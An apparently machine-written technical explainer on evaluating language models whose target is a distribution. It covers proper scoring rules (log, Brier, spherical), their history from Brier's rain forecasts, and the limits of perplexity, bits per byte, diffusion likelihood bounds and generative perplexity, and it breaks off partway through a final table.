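# Scoring rules for evaluating models whose target is a distribution

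## What does it mean for a model's target to be a distribution?

Most tests of a language model compare its answer with a correct one, but some tasks have no correct answer. A pollster may want a model to reproduce how a population would answer a questionnaire, and a novelist may want twenty different openings for the same story. Success in these tasks depends on how often the model gives each answer over many runs, so an evaluator has to grade the distribution of answers. This requires different tools from grading a single answer.

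If 60% of people answer A to a survey question, 30% answer B and 10% answer C, a model that stands in for these people should give those answers in the same proportions. Grading its answers one at a time doesn't reward this. If the most popular answer counts as correct, a model that matches the proportions perfectly scores 60%, while a model that always answers A scores 100%. If the grader instead compares each answer with that of a randomly chosen respondent, the first model matches 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1) and the second matches 60% of the time. Both tests favor the model that leaves out the 40% of people who answered B or C. Any single A, B or C is an acceptable answer, so a test that looks at one answer at a time can't detect that a model gives them in the wrong proportions.

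The 60/30/10 split is invented, but real survey questions produce similar splits. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% equally concerned and excited, and 9% more excited than concerned, while 1% gave no answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from the same observation that a simulated survey has no single correct answer, so evaluating it requires comparing distributions.

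### Distributions, samples and settings

A probability distribution assigns each possible answer a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A sample is one answer drawn according to those probabilities. Throughout, q stands for the target distribution (here 60/30/10) and p for the model's. Evaluators often cannot see either distribution directly and have to count samples. These counts vary by chance. For example, 200 samples from q will contain about 120 As, give or take seven or so.

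A language model has a separate p for every prompt, usually written p(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Reordering the options, or adding an instruction to answer as a retired farmer, changes p. The target is also conditional and must be defined for a particular population, question wording and date. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, so a model that matched the 2021 respondents perfectly would now be 15 points too low on that option.

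A model can also match a whole population without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A, but the model has these figures reversed. It still matches the overall 50/50 split, even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

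Sampling settings change p as well. At each step a language model assigns a number, a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature, written T, divides the logits before that conversion. The effect is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. Take a model that gives 60/30/10 at T = 1:

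- At T = 0.5 it gives about 78/20/2.
- At T = 2 it gives about 47/33/19.
- As T approaches zero, every answer becomes A.
- As T grows without limit, each option approaches a third.

Another common setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the same model drops option C and gives 67/33/0. These settings change the distribution substantially without changing the model's weights. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, and a good result at T = 1 may be weak evidence of how well a product performs at T = 0.3.

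Evaluators can't always choose the sampling settings, and when they can't, they can evaluate only the distribution the company serves. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to omit temperature and top-p. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lets callers omit either setting, but otherwise temperature must be 1.0 and top-p at least 0.99.

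### Three kinds of target

The target q can be a set of **frequencies that someone knows or has measured**. If a prompt asks for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, q is exact. If q comes from a survey, it is an estimate. Pew's full sample, for example, had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani note that survey shares also depend on weighting, question wording and option order, and warn against treating each percentage as exact. They use the term "distributional pluralism" for the aim of having a model give each answer as often as a stated population does.

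**The target can be a set of acceptable answers with no required frequencies**, as when a model writes stories, proposes research hypotheses or names a bakery. People can judge whether a story is acceptable, but nobody can say that 4% of stories should be about lighthouses. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) calls this aim valid output coverage and separates it from distributional alignment, where each output has a target probability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) draws the line less sharply. It describes creative writing, too, as having a distribution over valid responses, and it counts a narrow range of stories as a mismatch with a reference distribution.

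For scoring purposes, the separation seems the better choice. Stories come with no given q, so an evaluator who scores them with a formula that needs one has to make it up. The obvious way is to give every acceptable story the same probability, but that is a strong claim, because it means a strange story should appear as often as an ordinary one.

The same question can have either kind of target. Wu and Bodhwani imagine asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets, with three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Overton pluralism aims to present the range of views that people reasonably hold, so a response that sets out all three positions achieves it. Distributional pluralism requires the three answers to occur at the rates found in the population, which in this example are 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that gave each position a third of the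 time would do well on Overton pluralism and poorly on distributional pluralism.

**A body of text to imitate.** The datasets that Sorensen and colleagues assembled include large collections of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a particular format. Here q has frequencies in principle, because some process produced the texts and would produce more. A few hundred respondents are enough to estimate the frequencies of three survey options, but counting doesn't work for poems, because almost every poem in a collection occurs exactly once and the next one from the same source will almost certainly be new. An evaluator instead needs either the probability that the model gives to real texts it has not seen, or a way to judge whether two different texts are similar.

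### Three kinds of access to the model

How much an evaluator can learn about p depends on what the model outputs. Meister and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining a distribution, and most later work falls into the same three categories.

An evaluator may be able to read **the model's probabilities**. For a multiple-choice question, one call gives the next-token probabilities of "A", "B" and "C", with no sampling noise. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues point out that many different strings can express the same free-text answer, so the probability of one string is only part of the probability of the answer.

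A reasoning model's option probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, so a single measurement gives p for that chain of reasoning, while p for the prompt is an average over all the chains the model might have written. Often the probabilities are unavailable. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, although one contributor got them from GPT-5.1.

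**Samples** are available from any model that produces output. The evaluator asks the question in many separate calls and counts the answers. This takes more computation and adds noise, but it measures the behaviour that users get. Meister and colleagues reduced the computation by having the model write 30 answers in a single reply. This measures something slightly different, because each answer can depend on the previous ones. Hu and colleagues report that models tend to avoid repeating themselves in sequences that should be random.

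The evaluator can also ask for **stated percentages** in a single call, for example "60% A, 30% B, 10% C". These describe a distribution, but the model's own answers don't necessarily follow it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked the same model to describe the distribution, it gave 70/30. Describing was the easier task because the prompt had already supplied the numbers. Still, an evaluator who checked only the description would have passed the model even though it never answered B.

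Which of these counts as "the model's distribution" depends on the use. A pollster who only wants an estimate of the shares can take the stated percentages and ignore the rest. A simulation with a thousand artificial respondents needs a thousand separate answers, so the distribution of the samples matters. Software can draw those answers from the stated percentages with an ordinary random number generator. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that powerful models could also do this themselves when the prompt supplied a random seed, though they sampled poorly unaided. A model with a random number generator attached is a different system from the model alone, and it has its own p.

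### Four models to compare

Four imaginary models will serve as test cases for the scores. Each faces the same question, with a target of 60/30/10.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Collapsed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| Truncated | 65% | 35% | 0% |

The goal is the faithful model, for which p equals q. Real models can come close to the collapsed model. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a three-way target of 50/30/20, 98% of its answers were the first option. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97% of calls. Five other families of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) also picked certain numbers more often than others.

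Raising the temperature doesn't fix a model in this state. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14 between the two largest logits on some targets, and they calculate that a 70/30 split would then need a temperature near 17. At OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2, the odds would still be about a thousand to one.

The uniform model includes the right options but has no information about how many people choose each one. The truncated model's shares for A and B are each within five percentage points of the true shares, but it never answers C.

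The truncated model puts 10 percentage points of probability on the wrong option, compared with nearly 27 for the uniform model, so it is much better by that measure. A pollster would surely prefer it. Someone who wanted to hear every objection to a policy before adopting it might not, because the truncated model would never produce a view that one person in ten holds.

Wu and Bodhwani discuss almost the same case, a target of 70/20/10 and a model that gives 70/30/0. They argue that a single overall distance hides this kind of failure, and that evaluators should report missing answers separately. But the uniform model also misrepresents the people who answer C, because it makes them look more than three times as numerous as they are. Common scores rank the two models differently, and it is not obvious that they should agree.

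Those scores fall into three families. Likelihood and other proper scoring rules use the probability the model gave to answers drawn from the target, and their expected value is best when p equals q. Divergence estimates measure how far a set of samples from the model is from a set drawn from the target. Coverage and diversity scores measure how much of the acceptable range the model's outputs include, or how much the outputs differ from one another. Unless otherwise noted, scores are losses, so lower is better.

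## When does a score reward the true distribution?

An evaluator has people's answers to a survey question and a model that assigns a probability to each option. A scoring rule is a function S(p, i) that takes the model's whole distribution p and the option i that one respondent chose, and returns a loss. The evaluator averages this loss over the respondents. As the number of respondents grows, the average approaches the expected loss, S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ S(p, i), where qᵢ is the share of people who choose option i.

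A rule is proper if, whatever q is, no distribution has a lower expected loss than q. It is strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher expected loss. Suppose the evaluator looks only at the model's most probable option and assigns a loss of 1 whenever a respondent chose something else. This rule is proper because a faithful model's most probable option is always the one respondents choose most often, so no model can have a lower expected loss. With the 60/30/10 target, that loss is 0.4. But the collapsed and truncated models also have A as their most probable option, so they have the same expected loss and the rule is not strictly proper.

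### Paying for the probability of the answer

The simplest rule scores a model by the probability it gave to the answer that came up. If the model gave A 60% and the respondent chose A, it scores 0.60. On average, the faithful model scores 0.46 and the collapsed model 0.60, the same figures as for matching a random respondent. The truncated model averages 0.495, so it also beats the faithful one.

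The expected reward, Σ qᵢpᵢ, is an average of the population's shares weighted by the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the largest share. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2004) and point out that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

An evaluator can also arrive at the linear score by writing the observed answer as a vector with a one for the chosen option and zeros elsewhere, then summing the absolute differences between that vector and p. The total is always 2(1 − pᵢ), which is the linear score turned into a loss. The faithful model gets 1.08 and the collapsed model gets 0.80, so the collapsed model still does better. Squaring the differences before summing them fixes this and gives the Brier score.

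Specialists have used improper scores too. Gneiting and Raftery examined a criterion that statisticians used to choose between models. It adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance, so a forecaster minimizes it by predicting a single value with no spread. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe several scores for incomplete data in survival analysis that later turned out to be improper.

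### From weather forecasts to a general theory

The theory began with rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier worked. Forecasters there could improve their scores by "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the squared-difference score to remove this incentive. The score ranges from 0 for a forecast that is certain and correct to 2 for one that is certain and wrong.

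In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone with no skill would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, or 0.44 by saying 20% every time. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he states only certainties without the skill to justify them.

Brier showed that a forecaster who must give the same forecast every time does best by giving the observed frequencies. He didn't give a general definition of properness, and Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow. Border credits I. J. Good with proving that the log score is strictly proper. In *Rational Decisions* (1952), Good suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted a connection with information theory.

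According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of properness in 1956. He also stated, without proof, a theorem describing all proper scores for a finite set of outcomes. Leonard Savage developed this description in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery then made it rigorous and extended it to outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities such as air pressure.

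### The log, Brier and spherical scores

Written as losses, the three classic scores for observed option i are:

- **Log score:** −log pᵢ
- **Brier score:** 1 − 2pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ²
- **Spherical score:** −pᵢ / √(Σⱼ pⱼ²)

The Brier formula is the sum of squared differences, multiplied out. If a respondent chooses C, the faithful model's log, Brier and spherical losses are 2.303, 1.26 and −0.147. If the respondent chooses A, they are 0.511, 0.26 and −0.885. The log scores use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, turn the losses into rewards, and many use half of Brier's original figure for yes/no questions. Neither change affects how the models rank.

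The Brier formula also shows how to repair the linear score. Its −2pᵢ term is twice the linear reward, and its Σⱼ pⱼ² term is a penalty for concentration. On average, the collapsed model gets a reward of 1.20 and a penalty of 1.00, for a net score of 0.20. The faithful model gets a smaller reward, 0.92, but its penalty is only 0.46, so its net score is higher, at 0.46.

**The log score is strictly proper** because its expected loss splits into two parts:

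−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first part is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the answers are and doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, which is never negative. To prove this, set x = pᵢ/qᵢ in the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Multiplying by qᵢ and summing over the options that people actually choose gives Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ). The right side is at most zero because the q's add up to one and the p's to no more than one. The KL divergence is the negative of the left side, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ.

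**For the Brier score**, the expected loss is 1 − 2Σ qᵢpᵢ + Σ pᵢ². Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ² turns this into

(1 − Σ qᵢ²) + Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The model again cannot change the first bracket. The rest is the squared distance between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. Brier's rain figures fit this formula. The first bracket is 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42, and a forecast of 20% is off by 0.1 on both rain and no rain, which adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

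If p and q are viewed as vectors, the expected spherical score is minus the length of q times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best p points in the same direction as q. Since the entries of each vector sum to one, this p must equal q.

An evaluator can compare two models without knowing q. The part of the expected loss that depends only on q is the same for both models, so it cancels when one average loss is subtracted from the other. A single average is harder to interpret because it still includes that part. For example, the faithful model's expected log loss is 0.898, all of which is entropy.

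The same reasoning applies when the target distribution differs from prompt to prompt. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that a strictly proper score, averaged over prompts, is lowest only if the model has the right distribution for practically every prompt. Wu and Bodhwani's model, for example, reverses the 80% and 20% preferences of two groups. If each prompt names the respondent's group, the reversed model has an expected Brier loss of 1.04, compared with 0.32 for a faithful model and 0.50 for a model that ignores the groups and always gives 50/50.

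### Where proper scores come from

McCarthy and Savage's theorem shows that every proper score can be built from a concave function H(p), whose graph is a curve or surface shaped like an arch. The tangent line (or plane) at p determines the loss for a model that predicts p. If the true distribution is q, the expected loss is the height of that tangent at q. A tangent to an arch never passes below it, so the expected loss is at least H(q), and a model that predicts q achieves exactly that.

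We can check this with Brier's rain example. With two outcomes, his score comes from the arch H(p) = 2p(1 − p), which has height 0.32 and slope 1.2 at p = 0.2. At the true frequency of 0.3, the tangent from that point has height 0.32 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.44, which is the loss Brier calculated. The arch has height 0.42 at 0.3.

The converse of the theorem also holds. For a fixed p, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the q's, so its graph is a straight line or flat plane. As q varies, a proper score's lowest achievable expected loss follows the lower edge of all these graphs, which is always concave. (Gneiting and Raftery use rewards instead of losses, so their function is convex.) Choosing the entropy as the concave function gives the log score, 1 − Σ pᵢ² gives the Brier score, and minus the length of p gives the spherical score.

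The gap between the tangent and the arch is a Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and squared distance. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) proves that every proper score can be written in terms of a Bregman divergence. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how to measure closeness between distributions, as *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) also notes.

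Some familiar distances don't belong to this family. Waghmare and Ziegel note that total variation, the share of probability that sits on the wrong option, doesn't correspond to any proper scoring rule. An evaluator who knows q can calculate it directly, but no loss for single answers averages out to total variation plus a constant that depends only on q.

### Why the log score needs only one probability

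The log score uses only the probability of the answer that occurred, a property called locality. The Brier and spherical scores also use the probabilities of the answers that didn't occur. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that the log score is essentially the only smooth, local proper score, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

Suppose the loss is a function s(pᵢ) of the observed answer's probability. Moving a tiny amount of probability from B to A changes the expected loss in proportion to q_A s′(p_A) − q_B s′(p_B), where s′ is the slope of s. At the p that minimizes the expected loss, this difference must be zero. For a proper score, that p is q, so q_A s′(q_A) = q_B s′(q_B). Because C can take the remaining probability, this must hold for any two probabilities that add up to less than one. So x·s′(x) must be the same for every x, which is true only if s is a logarithm.

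The argument fails with two outcomes, because q_B is always 1 − q_A and the condition is much weaker. The Brier score then satisfies the condition, since it reduces to 2(1 − pᵢ)². *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (2015) therefore states the result for three or more outcomes.

Locality matters a great deal for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody can add up the squared probabilities of all of them. The log score uses only the probability of the text that a person wrote.

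It is less clear whether locality is desirable in itself. Bernardo thought that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth, or to a small interval around it. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists have wanted credit for near misses. The same question arises with surveys whose options have an order, such as Pew's scale from more concerned to more excited. Suppose A, B and C are ordered and two models each shift 10 percentage points away from A, one to B and the other to C. Their squared distance from the target is the same, 0.02, although the second model shifts that probability twice as far. Some scores account for distance, such as Gneiting and Raftery's energy score.

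### Proper scores disagree about imperfect models

These are the expected losses for the four models. For the Brier score, the squared distance to the target is in brackets.

| Model | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.898 | 0.540 (0) | −0.678 |
| Uniform | 1.099 | 0.667 (0.127) | −0.577 |
| Truncated | infinite | 0.555 (0.015) | −0.671 |
| Collapsed | infinite | 0.800 (0.26) | −0.600 |

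All three scores rank the faithful model first, but they order the other three models differently. The log score ranks the uniform model second and ties the truncated and collapsed models for last. The Brier score ranks the truncated model second, the uniform model third and the collapsed model last. The spherical score also ranks the truncated model second, but it ranks the collapsed model above the uniform one.

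More data wouldn't settle this, because these are exact expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel make the same point about forecasters in general and say that one has to choose a score to suit the application.

The truncated model's average log loss becomes infinite as soon as one respondent answers C, but only because the model gives C zero probability. If it gave C 1%, taken equally from A and B, its expected log loss would be 1.043, better than the uniform model's. At 0.1% it would be 1.265, which is worse. These changes have little effect on the Brier score, where the squared distance is 0.012 at 1% and 0.015 at both 0.1% and zero. So under the log score, a difference of less than one percentage point in the probability of C can reverse the ranking of the two models.

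When a target has many rare answers, the Brier and spherical scores may penalize a model very little for leaving out nearly all of them. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with 100 options, where the target gives one option 90.1% and each of the others 0.1%. A model that always gives the most common answer leaves out the other 99, which together make up nearly a tenth of the target. When scores are written as rewards, the model's expected Brier score is 0.8020 out of a possible 0.8119, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010 out of a possible 0.9011. Its expected log score is minus infinity, because it gives the other 99 options zero probability.

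When errors are small, the Brier score weights the squared error on each option equally, while the log score roughly divides it by the option's probability. An error of one percentage point on C therefore counts about six times as much under the log score as the same error on A.

Scores can also be compared by considering who would use the model's probabilities. Suppose several people want to know whether a respondent will answer C, and each will take a precaution if the probability is above a personal threshold. Someone who would lose a lot from a missed C has a low threshold. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's result that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes/no question is a weighted total of such users' losses, where the choice of score determines the weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold of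 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, and its weights grow without limit towards zero and one.

This suggests using the Brier score for the pollster and the log score for the person looking for rare objections, whose threshold is low. I would still hesitate to choose between two real models based on an infinite loss, since replacing a zero with a tiny probability makes the loss finite without noticeably improving the model. Both scores are proper, so we can't use properness to determine how much it matters when a model drops a small minority's answer.

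### Training language models with other scores

A proper score can also serve as a training objective, and language models have nearly always been trained with the log score. Shao and colleagues tried the Brier and spherical scores instead. Both require a sum over every possible outcome, which is infeasible for whole texts, so the researchers scored one token at a time and summed over the vocabulary. A model that has the right distribution for every next token also has the right distribution over whole texts.

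In one study, translation and summarization models trained from scratch learned fastest and performed best with the log score, followed by the spherical score and then the Brier score. The spherical and Brier scores helped more when used to fine-tune models already trained on the log score. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, with the Brier score instead of the log score raised its English-to-German BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 25.42 to 29.15.

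These gains don't show that the models' distributions improved. The researchers generated translations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable output, so BLEU measured the quality of something close to each model's most probable translation. In one translation experiment, they also tracked the scores during fine-tuning. Training on either Brier or spherical loss improved the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU, but made the log score significantly worse. So proper scores can also disagree during training, when an imperfect model moves closer to the target by one measure and further away by another.

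*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) applied Brier loss to models that generate text by gradually removing noise from token embeddings. Starting from the same pretrained models and with equal amounts of further training, Brier loss beat both the log score and a squared error on the embeddings. The main measure was generative perplexity, on which Brier loss averaged 34.87 and 80.08 on two standard text collections. Generative perplexity depends on the probability a second model assigns to the generated text, so it isn't a proper score for the model that produced the text.

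## What does perplexity measure, on real text and on generated text?

Held-out perplexity is the log score applied to a body of text. The evaluator takes real texts that were not in the model's training data and adds up the model's log loss on every token. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the average loss per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity:

PPL = exp(Σ −log p(x) / Σ L(x))

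Both sums run over the held-out texts x, and L(x) is the number of tokens in x. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. If the survey answers A, B and C are one token each, the expected perplexity is 2.45 (the exponential of 0.898) for the faithful model, 3 for the uniform model, and infinite for the truncated and collapsed models. Taking the exponential preserves the order of the losses, so perplexity ranks models the same way the log score does.

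### When two perplexities are comparable

Part of every perplexity comes from the entropy of the text itself, which no model can remove. To compare two models, an evaluator has to keep that part the same by using the same texts, tokenization and amount of preceding context.

The amount of context alone can change perplexity a lot. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to score passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit. Perplexity was 15.14 for passages of 1,024 tokens and 25.96 for passages of 128 tokens, because more of the tokens in a short passage come early, with little text before them to help predict them. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports 17.1 with the same scorer, collection and 1,024-token length, but a different sample of texts. A two-point gap between perplexities from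 different papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

Perplexity depends on how text is divided into tokens because it is calculated from the average loss per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 60 nats. The first model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides the passage into 20 tokens, and the second model's divides it into 25. The first model's perplexity is then 20.1 and the second's is 11.0. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text, recommends using the same vocabulary for all models where possible.

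Where that isn't possible, the usual substitute is bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Both models in the example get 0.87. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes bits per byte, perplexity per word and perplexity per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). They found that bits per byte favors some vocabularies even when the models are untrained and give every token the same probability. The best-scoring vocabulary size was about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 117,000 on Russian and 504 on Hindi.

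They also prove that no metric can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two, which seem the right ones to keep for judging whether p matches q. Untrained models with different tokenizers give different probabilities to the same string, so a strictly proper score should separate them. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute the whole difference between two models' scores to what they learned.

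### What a good likelihood leaves out

Held-out perplexity uses the probabilities a model gives to real text, not the text the model generates. If a company serves the faithful model with a top-p threshold of 0.85, users will never see answer C, but perplexity computed from the untruncated probabilities stays at 2.45. Scoring the truncated distribution would fix this, but the expected perplexity would then be infinite.

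**One meaning can have many wordings.** Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a multiple-choice answer into the loss from giving one of the listed options at all, from choosing the correct one, and from spelling it out. Only the second part affects accuracy. The same split applies to opinions in free text. For example, if opinions are divided 60/30/10, a model that has the right shares but gives a respondent's exact wording a 1% chance, given the opinion, has an expected loss of 0.898 + 4.605 = 5.50. A model that gives each opinion a third, but each wording a 2% chance, has a lower loss of 1.099 + 3.912 = 5.01. Wording should count if the target is the text, but a pollster who wants the shares would choose the wrong model by this measure.

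Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of a 24-layer network, which other researchers had trained with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's own text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 for grammar to −0.30 for mathematics problems, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models differed only in their tokenizers and their benchmark scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs of one model would.

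Perplexity can also rank a less accurate model higher. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to get a better perplexity. This is a drawback when only the top answer matters, but when the target is a distribution, the penalty for unjustified confidence is the reason to use a proper score.

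**A model can have good likelihood and still generate bad samples.** *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) is the classic statement of this point. It discusses images, and its main example comes from earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. The example mixes an excellent model with noise, so that 99% of samples are noise and 1% come from the model. The mixture gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gave it, so the loss on each image rises by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. That increase is small, because the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

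By the same arithmetic, 4.61 nats spread over 1,024 tokens of text is 0.0045 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to at most 20.09. The mixture still scores worse, as strict propriety requires, but the difference is too small to worry about. It would be obvious with a short answer such as the one to the survey question, where a mixture of 1% faithful and 99% collapsed has a perplexity of 11.4, against 2.45 for the faithful model.

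The opposite failure is also easy to produce, since a lookup table of training images gives convincing samples but a terrible likelihood on unseen images. Theis and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which likelihood did correlate with how well samples fooled people, but it used small image patches and models trained with the same objective. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse sample quality, as measured by a distance between image features.

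This matters less when the model is given the start of a real text. The noisy mixture would then almost certainly continue with the good model, because noise would almost never have produced that start. Held-out perplexity is therefore better evidence of how a model completes real text than of what it writes without a prompt.

### Diffusion models and likelihood bounds

An ordinary, autoregressive language model writes one token after another, and its likelihood is easy to compute. A diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens (or from noise in a continuous space) and refines many positions at once. A great many routes lead to the same final text. Its probability is a sum over all of them, and nobody can calculate that sum for realistic texts. Researchers report an upper bound on the loss instead:

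reported loss = true loss + gap

To compute the bound, the evaluator chooses a reference distribution over the hidden states that might have led to the text. The gap is the KL divergence between this reference and the model's own distribution over those states, given the text. It is never negative and is usually unknown. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) warn in *Generative Frontiers* that the gap differs between types of model, so a lower reported loss can come from a better model or from a smaller gap.

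Jiang, Chen and colleagues construct two pairs of models that show how bad this can get. Losses are in nats.

| | Reported | True loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First pair, model B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Second pair, model A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Second pair, model B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The reported numbers are identical in the two pairs, but A is the better model in the first pair and B is the better model in the second, so the bounds can't determine the ranking. This example isn't evidence that any published ranking is wrong.

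If a diffusion model's upper bound on loss is lower than an autoregressive model's exact loss on the same text, the diffusion model's true loss must also be lower. If the bound is higher, we can't tell which model has the lower loss.

The choice of reference can change the reported perplexity even when the model stays the same. For LangFlow, a continuous diffusion model, Jiang, Chen and colleagues reduced the spread of the reference noise by 1%, and the reported perplexity rose from 34.73 to 37.45. They found no spread that gave a perplexity below 34.73. The gap between the bound and the true loss could still be large, because a reference centered in the wrong place can have the same best spread. Evaluators can also tighten a bound by averaging over many draws of the hidden states, but random errors in the calculation can then push the estimate below the true loss, and this looks the same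 as a tighter bound.

Even an exact likelihood would not account for the sampler, which matters a great deal for diffusion models. The sampler draws tokens that appear in the same step independently, so a model filling in a two-word city name can pair "New" with "Angeles". Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, work through a case with two tokens that should agree 70% of the time. Half the time the sampler reveals both at once, and they agree only by chance, at 50%. The other half it reveals them in turn and they agree 70% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. Sharpening the predictions until the tokens agree 90% of the time when revealed in turn makes each prediction worse but brings the overall rate to exactly the correct 70%.

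A similar effect appears in real models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 worsened held-out loss in all 15 combinations of checkpoint and number of steps. When the sampler also used less precise random numbers, which sharpens the output further, a language-model judge rated the samples both better and more varied at all four step counts tested. Anyone choosing by held-out loss alone would have rejected the sampler the judge preferred.

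### Generative perplexity reverses the roles

Many researchers who work on diffusion models now use generative perplexity. They sample texts from the model and compute the perplexity of those texts under a second, fixed model, usually GPT-2-large. This requires only samples from the model under test.

It resembles held-out perplexity, but the two distributions have swapped places. Write r for the scorer's distribution and H for entropy. The expected losses per text, before dividing by length and taking the exponential, are:

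- **Held-out:** H(q) + KL(q‖p), an average over real texts
- **Generative:** H(p) + KL(p‖r), an average over the model's texts

H(q) in the first line is the same for every model, but H(p) in the second depends on the model being tested. A model can lower its generative perplexity by matching the scorer's distribution more closely or by producing less varied text, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone.

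The reversed divergence doesn't prevent this, because it penalizes a model for writing texts that have low probability under the scorer, but not for leaving out texts that have high probability. The sum of the two terms is the average of −log r(x) over the model's outputs, and an average can't be lower than its smallest item. The generator that minimizes the sum therefore writes the scorer's most probable text every time.

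The four imaginary models show this even with a perfect scorer, one for which r equals q:

| Model | Held-out perplexity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Uniform | 3.00 | 3.82 |
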